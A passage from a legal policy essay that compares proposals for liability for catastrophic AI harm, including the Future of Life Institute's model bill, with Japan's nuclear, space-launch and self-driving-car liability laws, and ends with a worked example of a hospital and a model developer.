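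*Government Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, a law review article, recommends a scheme similar to the Price-Anderson Act. In November 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for his work on deep learning, also called for nuclear-style insurance for AI. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* favours compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI, but would address uninsurable catastrophes through larger punitive damages. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* more modestly proposes that the American government ask insurers what imagined AI catastrophes would cost, as it already does for terrorist attacks.

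### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, offers American state legislatures a model bill called the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable but would not channel liability to them.

The bill applies when an AI model kills at least 100 people, seriously injures or sickens at least 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. Deaths, injuries and property damage can accumulate over twelve months, but near misses do not count. These thresholds are much clearer than Trout's. The bill covers developers that have carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ calculations and that develop or control a model capable of such harm. They could not defend themselves by arguing that the model had acted autonomously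 or contrary to its design.

In its summary of the bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims cannot be expected to prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory. It also objects that developers use contracts to shift liability to smaller companies that cannot test or repair the model. The bill would void any contract that makes another company cover a frontier developer's liability under the bill.

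The bill exempts cloud providers, users, and deployers (the companies and public bodies that use AI systems) from the liability it creates, but it expressly preserves all other claims against them. For example, patients could still sue a hospital for negligence if it used a model carelessly. Article 4 of Japan's nuclear compensation law, by contrast, bars claims of this kind against anyone but the operator.

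Several developers could also be liable for the same catastrophe, such as when one has built on another's model. Victims could recover the full amount from any of them, and the developers would then divide the compensation according to how much each contributed to the harm. A parent company would also be liable if it managed the development or release of models from day to day. In Japan, by contrast, the Mito District Court held that Article 4 protected the parent of the fuel company JCO.

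The bill neither caps damages nor requires insurance. A state's attorney general can seek civil penalties, which are separate from compensation and limited to $5 million per violation except where critical infrastructure is involved.

### Nuclear law beyond America

Olga Moiseeva and Dmitry Baydarov also start from nuclear law, but from its international and Russian versions. Moiseeva teaches at a nuclear research university in Moscow, and Baydarov is a director at Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation. *Allocation of liability in the regulation of artificial intelligence* describes nuclear liability as strict, exclusive and limited, but proposes extending only strict liability to AI in other industries. Moiseeva and Baydarov would apply it mainly to generative AI, where mistakes have grave consequences and people cannot always supervise the system effectively. They reason that whoever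 decides to use such a system accepts liability without fault. This reasoning applies to the deployer at least as much as the developer, so their article only partly supports Trout.

Few writers on AI mention Japan, and Moiseeva and Baydarov do not. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) cite Fukushima as a warning about how organizations handle risk. They draw on Juraku and Sugawara's finding that Japan's nuclear governance before the accident encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, so that serious problems persisted despite formal compliance. Kierans and colleagues fear that AI companies could repeat this pattern when they use their most advanced systems internally, where regulators cannot see them. They want the main American framework for managing AI risk to include guidance on preventing this. They use Price-Anderson as their example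 of a liability cap and do not use the 1961 Act as a precedent.

### The proposals compared with Fukushima

None of these writers tests a liability proposal against what happened to TEPCO. TEPCO had unlimited liability but could not pay, which supports Trout's case for compulsory insurance and shows a gap in the Future of Life Institute's bill. If a catastrophe bankrupted a developer, the bill would not promise victims any help from the state. Unlike victims in Japan, they could still sue other companies under ordinary law, though they would usually have to prove negligence or a defect.

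Japan required far too little insurance. TEPCO's compensation has reached almost a hundred times the required ¥120 billion, which the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum once converted to $1.08 billion. Trout's minimum of $2 billion is only about twice that requirement, so it would be useful mainly for the inspections that came with it. Fukushima provides little evidence of whether such inspections would work, because the state provided TEPCO's tsunami cover and no private insurer had money at stake on the height of its sea wall. Trout's ban on exclusions is meant to prevent the same situation with AI.

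A cap of $200 billion looks adequate by comparison. At the same exchange rate, the Japanese government's estimate of ¥15.4 trillion for everything except decommissioning is about $139 billion. Paying for harm below the cap is the harder problem, since insurers might supply $20 billion at most and a start-up could not supply the rest. For harm above the cap, victims could claim nothing from the developer and exclusive liability would stop them from suing anyone else, so they would depend on the state. Japan's government did help after Fukushima, but parliament took five months to decide how. State insurance of the kind Trout proposes would set the government's share and collect premiums before an accident.

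American reactor operators also insure one another. As Reddy explains in a short essay on AI insurance, each owes an extra premium if any reactor has a major accident, which gives them all a reason to monitor one another. Japan made its other operators contribute too, but only after the 2011 Fukushima accident, too late to prompt them to monitor TEPCO. A mutual insurer formed by AI developers could create that incentive before an accident happens.

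### Would developers stop looking for risks?

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argues that liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the dangers of their own models. When a company tests for a danger and finds it, the company creates evidence that its product can cause harm and that it knew about the danger. Plaintiffs can use this evidence to prove causation and to seek punitive damages. This happens with other dangerous products, but Ramakrishnan thinks it matters more for AI because society relies heavily on a few developers to discover the risks.

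Supporters of strict liability can reply that evidence of carelessness matters less when victims don't have to prove fault. Ramakrishnan only partly accepts this, because proof that a company knew of a danger can still increase punitive damages and awards for suffering. Such evidence matters less under Japan's rule, where the degree of TEPCO's negligence would ordinarily not affect even damages for distress. But what TEPCO's executives knew did matter in the shareholders' suit against them.

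Strict liability doesn't help victims prove causation, and Ramakrishnan thinks it may make this harder. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep records showing that an attacker used it. If the developer instead publishes the model's weights, the numbers anyone needs to run a copy, victims may never be able to prove which model the attacker used. Strict liability and negligence both therefore give the developer a reason to publish the weights, even though this is riskier, but a court applying a negligence rule could count that choice against it. The Future of Life Institute's bill makes developers liable for foreseeable catastrophes from published weights for five years, but victims would still have to trace the harm to the model.

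Ramakrishnan also prefers negligence when the possible harm exceeds a developer's wealth. A company worth less than $1 trillion might be able to release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1 per cent risk of disaster, but the disaster would do $5 trillion of damage with the more profitable release and $1 trillion with the other. Under strict liability, the company loses everything in either disaster, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the company took reasonable care. This is a real advantage, but it depends on courts being able to recognize reasonable care. Under a negligence rule, compensation for Fukushima's victims would have depended on the 2002 earthquake assessment, which Japanese courts have disagreed about for years.

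Trout would deal with secrecy by combining no-fault liability with disclosure laws. In cybersecurity, lawyers supplied by insurers have sometimes stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Trout argues that laws requiring companies to report breaches have since pushed insurers and their customers back towards preventing harm, and welcomes California's new law requiring large AI developers to report their safeguards. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to investigate or disclose harm, but doubts that any change to liability law would be enough. He wants regulators or independent experts to have the legal power to check developers' work before anything goes wrong.

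## Which company in an AI supply chain should be liable

Japan's Act makes the company that runs a reactor liable and shields the companies that designed and built it. In an AI supply chain, the deployer runs the system and the developer designs the model, so a literal copy of the Act would make the deployer liable and shield the developer. Patients harmed by a hospital's faulty model could claim from the hospital but not from the company that trained the model. Trout and the Future of Life Institute want nearly the opposite. Trout borrows channeling, the nuclear-law rule that places liability on one company, but applies it to the developer, whose role resembles General Electric's as reactor designer, rather than to the deployer, whose role resembles TEPCO's as operator.

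Many AI developers are partly operators, because they run their models on their own servers and sell access over the internet. They maintain their systems, can monitor how customers use them and can switch them off. GE, as a reactor maker, could do none of this at Fukushima Daiichi. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of that control and is closer to a reactor maker.

### How to recognize the liable party

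A nuclear operator is easy to identify because it holds the licence for a plant that stays in one place, and because the Act covers a recognizable kind of damage. *Strict Liability and State Indemnification under Japanese Law* (Souichirou Kozuka, 2017) describes this as damage from nuclear fission or from the radiation or toxicity of nuclear fuel. After the meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi, people who fled the surrounding towns knew which company ran the reactors.

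AI systems mostly lack these markers. A company usually needs no licence to deploy a model, and copies of one model can run in many countries at once. The harm alone also doesn't show whether AI caused it, since a fatal dose of a drug looks the same whether a doctor or a program chose it. Developers of the largest models are fairly easy to define in a statute, because few companies can afford the training. The Future of Life Institute's bill defines them by the number of calculations in a training run. But victims are more likely to know the deployer, and may not know whose model it used.

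*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Ha-Chi Tran, 2026) gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American developer's open model. The chatbot gives people false health information. The local company's liability is relatively clear, but the law has not settled whether the American developer is also liable. The party that victims can most easily find and sue may therefore have the least money.

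### Tran's objections to channeling

Tran draws on the Paris and Vienna conventions and the Price-Anderson Act, not on Japan's Act, but the objections apply to any law that channels liability. One is that nuclear operators are large companies with the capital to absorb risk, while many AI deployers are start-ups or small businesses, particularly in poorer countries. Fukushima weakens this contrast, because TEPCO could not pay either. But the Japanese government had strong reasons to keep TEPCO in business and would have far fewer to rescue a small software company.

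Tran also argues that responsibility in AI is so diffuse, and each company's contribution so hard to trace, that deciding where to channel liability is "arguably bordering on the practically infeasible". An error might come from the training data, a later company's changes to the model or the way a customer used it. But channeling exists partly to spare victims this inquiry. Evacuees could claim compensation from TEPCO without anyone first dividing the blame between it and the reactor makers. A legislature can choose the liable party by its role, as Japan did, without knowing who will cause the next accident. Tracing the cause is necessary only if the company that paid seeks recourse against the others.

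Weil and Arnold (2025) are more optimistic in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on that group's report about frontier models. They expect that it will generally be feasible to attribute harm to a particular AI system and to hold the companies that trained and deployed it accountable. Part of Tran's objection could still hold, because investigators may establish which model a hospital used without being able to tell whether the training or the hospital's own settings produced the error.

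Tran's remaining objection is that channeling liability to one company lets other negligent parties escape. Germany and Austria contested the drafting of the Paris Convention, which Tran relates to a concern that channeling puts efficiency ahead of justice. Japan's experience supports the objection, since the suits against the reactor makers ended without any court deciding whether the reactors were defective. The objection applies whether the law channels liability to the developer or the deployer, because the other is protected even if it was careless.

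### Who can prevent the harm

The main argument for holding the developer liable, made by Trout, is that it can prevent catastrophic harm at the lowest cost. Tran's description of the supply chain partly supports this. Errors in a base model spread to the many products that other companies build on it, so a developer that removes a flaw removes it for all of them. A hospital that uses the model over the internet can test it, restrict its use or stop using it, but cannot repair it. TEPCO was in a stronger position than such a hospital because it could have built a higher sea wall or moved its generators without asking GE.

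Deployers still control much of the risk. In April 2026 Japan's economy ministry published *AI利活用における民事責任の解釈適用に関する手引き*, a guide to civil liability for AI, which includes a hypothetical case of a warehouse robot that injures a worker. In one version, a software bug stops the robot from braking at the intended distance. The manufacturer is then probably liable for a design defect, because the warehouse could not reasonably have planned for the bug. In another, the warehouse ignores the manufacturer's instructions and lets dirt build up on the robot's sensors. If the robot could detect the dirt and warn about it, the warehouse is probably liable and the manufacturer is not. If the law always held the same one of them solely liable, the other would have less reason to prevent accidents, whether by cleaning the sensors or by finding the bug.

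Weil and Arnold favour giving developers, users and intermediaries wide freedom to waive liability or divide it by contract. They expect such contracts to work better when each side has good information about the risks. They make an exception for harm to third parties, who have no contract with any of the companies and so have had no chance to bargain over the risk. Weil and Arnold also write that "AI companies" are often best placed to find cost-effective precautions, but they do not single out developers.

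Japan's nuclear law also lets an operator and a supplier agree on recourse, but early reactor buyers gave up their right to it, and AI buyers may be doing the same. Experts advising the economy ministry observed that contracts for business tools such as route-planning software often make the vendor liable only for intent or gross negligence. A well-informed buyer might accept such a clause in return for a lower price, but the lower price does not help an injured bystander if the buyer cannot pay and the bystander has no legal claim against the vendor.

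### Rockets

Japan used channeling again in the Space Activities Act of November 2016, which was modeled on the 1961 nuclear law. Kozuka compares the two. A company that launches a rocket is strictly liable if the rocket, or a satellite that has not separated from it correctly, causes damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight. No one else is liable for this damage, including the makers of the rocket's components. The Act also requires insurance and allows the government to sign an indemnity agreement with the launch company.

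Once a satellite has separated correctly, the company that controls it is strictly liable if it falls and causes damage. Parliament did not extend channeling to this stage, so victims may also sue others under ordinary law. For damage in orbit, the Civil Code still requires intent or negligence. The space law therefore transfers strict liability from one company to another at a defined moment. A law on AI could try to do the same when a developer releases a model's weights or a customer modifies the model, though it would be harder to tell from either event who caused a later accident.

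The drafters dropped the nuclear law's exemption for exceptionally grave natural disasters and left courts to consider a disaster's contribution when they assess liability. They also made state support more generous. An indemnity agreement under the space law can cover losses above the insured amount, for which the nuclear law promises only unspecified aid. Kozuka describes the indemnity as a subsidy and concludes that it limits a launch company's liability in practice to what its insurance will pay.

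Kozuka attributes the difference to international competition. The United States and France already protected their launch industries, and Japan wanted to compete with them, whereas its power companies served domestic markets. Channeling helps a launch company attract business because its component suppliers, some of them small, need not fear lawsuits. It also protects customers, since the owner of a satellite on board need not worry about claims that the satellite contributed to an accident.

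Kozuka does not discuss AI, but the space law is a closer precedent for Trout's proposal than the nuclear law because it protects customers. If the developer is treated like the launch company, the deployers are its customers, and channeling shields them. The concern for small suppliers does not support shielding a developer that is far richer than the companies using its model.

### Self-driving cars

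For car accidents, Japan allows claims against several parties. Under a 1955 law, the keeper of a vehicle, usually its owner or a transport company, is liable for deaths and injuries unless the keeper proves, among other things, that the vehicle had no defect. This is close to strict liability, and it makes the keeper liable for the manufacturer's mistakes as well as the driver's.

A transport ministry panel considered whether the keeper should still be liable when software does the driving. Its report, *自動運転における損害賠償責任に関する研究会 報告書* (2018), covered the period from 2020 to 2025 and cars that can drive themselves in some conditions. The panel recommended that the keeper remain liable. It reasoned that the keeper still controls the vehicle and benefits from its use, that victims need quick payment, and that automated and ordinary cars would share the roads for years.

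Some members wanted to make carmakers strictly liable for accidents while the automated system was driving, unless they could prove that the system had no defect. They argued, much as Trout does about AI developers, that carmakers were best able to prevent such accidents. Critics replied that liability without a time limit after the sale would be excessive. They also did not see why the law should concentrate liability (責任集中, the Japanese term for channeling) on carmakers when parts makers and others were involved. Even this proposal would not have channeled liability as nuclear law does, because victims could still have claimed from the keeper. The panel also considered making carmakers pay part of the premiums for compulsory insurance, but doubted that anyone could calculate their shares fairly.

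Instead, the panel proposed making it easier for insurers to recover money from carmakers. An insurer that has paid a victim can claim against the manufacturer if the car was defective, but the transport ministry acknowledged that insurers already found this difficult and that automation could make it harder. The panel suggested that automated cars carry event data recorders that anyone could read with commercially available equipment, that insurers and manufacturers cooperate in analysing crashes, and that a body investigate accidents and make its findings available for these claims. A deployer that wanted to recover money from an AI developer would need similar evidence, including a record of the model's inputs and outputs.

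Hacked cars would be treated differently. A keeper who has taken proper security measures is generally not liable if a stranger takes control of the car. The panel proposed that the levy-funded state scheme for victims of hit-and-run drivers should also pay victims of hacked cars. The state could then seek to recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect had let the hacker in.

The arrangement suits cars partly because keepers must be insured and a single crash does limited harm. An AI catastrophe could cause losses many times larger than any deployer's insurance would cover. The panel also treated its answer as provisional. It called for a review in the early 2020s that might consider making the carmaker liable first, and it asked whether a person who only tells a fully automated car where to go controls it. Many AI deployers have similarly weak control over their systems.

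### The economy ministry's guide to AI liability

The economy ministry's guide only interprets existing law, so it does not introduce channeling. Victims can sue the deployer, the developer or both, but under the Civil Code they must normally prove negligence. Japan's Product Liability Act requires proof of a defect instead of negligence, but it covers only movable goods. It can therefore apply to the software in a robot but not to a model that a customer uses over the internet.

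The ministry distinguishes AI that assists a person's judgment from AI that replaces it. With an assistive system, the deployer must take as much care as it would without AI. The developer is rarely liable to outsiders if it has explained the system's limits, because it can expect a person to check the results. The guide gives the example of a lawyer who relies on false information about court precedents from a research tool, which one company built using another's language model. The lawyer is probably liable to the client, but the two technology companies probably are not. The ministry's experts added that the client would normally sue the lawyer, since clients cannot see the arrangements between the companies, and that the companies would mostly face liability when the lawyer sought to recover the money from them. In practice this resembles the nuclear law, because the client would normally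 sue the deployer rather than its suppliers, but the client remains free to sue all of them.

An AI system counts as replacing human judgment only if it offers benefits that people could not provide themselves and is accurate and safe enough, which generally means at least as good as an ordinary person doing the same work. If a system qualifies, the deployer must set up and run the process carefully but need not check every result, and the developer must meet a higher standard of design and explanation. If both companies have met their duties, a person harmed by a software error may have no claim against either, a gap that strict liability would close.

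Victims could also struggle to prove causation. The ministry imagines a company that should have used an inspection system with 90 per cent accuracy but used one with 70 per cent, which missed a dangerous object. It may be impossible to tell whether the better system would have found it. The Fukushima claims against the state failed because of the same kind of problem, but those against TEPCO, which was strictly liable, did not.

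The ministry did not examine systems that use open-source models, such as the chatbot in Tran's example.

### A hospital, a developer and ¥500 billion of harm

Suppose a hospital worth ¥20 billion uses a system built on a model from a developer worth ¥5 trillion, and a flaw in the model causes ¥500 billion of harm. Suppose also that neither company has insurance, the state offers no help, and victims can claim everything the liable company owns.

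If the law channels liability to the hospital, victims recover ¥20 billion, or 4 per cent of their losses, and the developer owes them nothing. A contract might give the hospital recourse against the developer, but if that recourse covers only what the hospital has paid, a bankrupt hospital may recover little more than ¥20 billion. If the law channels liability to the developer, victims recover the full ¥500 billion, which is a tenth of the developer's wealth.

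The result is less certain if the hospital is strictly liable and victims keep their ordinary claims against the developer. They can collect ¥20 billion from the hospital without proving fault, but must prove the developer's negligence to collect the other ¥480 billion. With an even chance of success, they would collect ¥260 billion on average. The chance might be lower in Japan. If the law required a doctor to make the final decision, the system would count as assistive under the economy ministry's approach, and the developer would rarely be liable.

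The same figures show who has reason to prevent the flaw. Suppose the developer could fix it before release, lowering the chance of the disaster by one percentage point. The fix would be worth ¥5 billion to society. The table gives its value to each company, assuming an even chance of proving negligence and no recourse between the companies.

| Arrangement | Victims recover | Value of the fix to the developer | Value of the fix to the hospital |
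|---|---|---|---|
| Channeling to the hospital | ¥20 billion | Nothing | ¥200 million |
| Channeling to the developer | ¥500 billion | ¥5 billion | Nothing |
| Hospital liable, claims against the developer preserved | ¥500 billion if they prove negligence, otherwise ¥20 billion | ¥2.4 billion | ¥200 million |

If the fix costs ¥1 billion, the developer has a financial reason to pay for it unless the law channels liability to the hospital. If it costs ¥3 billion, the developer has enough reason only if the law channels liability to the developer. The hospital would not pay for the fix at either price, even if the developer agreed to carry it out. But the hospital could refuse to buy the system, and fear of losing customers might lead the developer to make the fix even without liability.

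The example favours making the developer liable because the flaw is in the model and the developer is rich. Suppose instead that the hospital caused the harm by ignoring the developer's clear warnings. If liability were channeled to the developer, victims would still recover everything, but the hospital would owe them nothing and would have less reason to heed the next warning. The developer could demand reimbursement by contract, but it could recover no more than the hospital's ¥20 billion. The Future of Life Institute's bill would avoid this problem by preserving claims against deployers. A start-up developer worth ¥10 billion would also be a worse choice than the hospital, since victims would recover half as much from it.

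Even ¥5 trillion may not be enough if many hospitals use the same model, because the flaw could harm patients in all of them before anyone noticed it. Losses of this size at ten hospitals would use up everything the developer owned, and under channeling the patients of an eleventh could not claim compensation from their own hospital.
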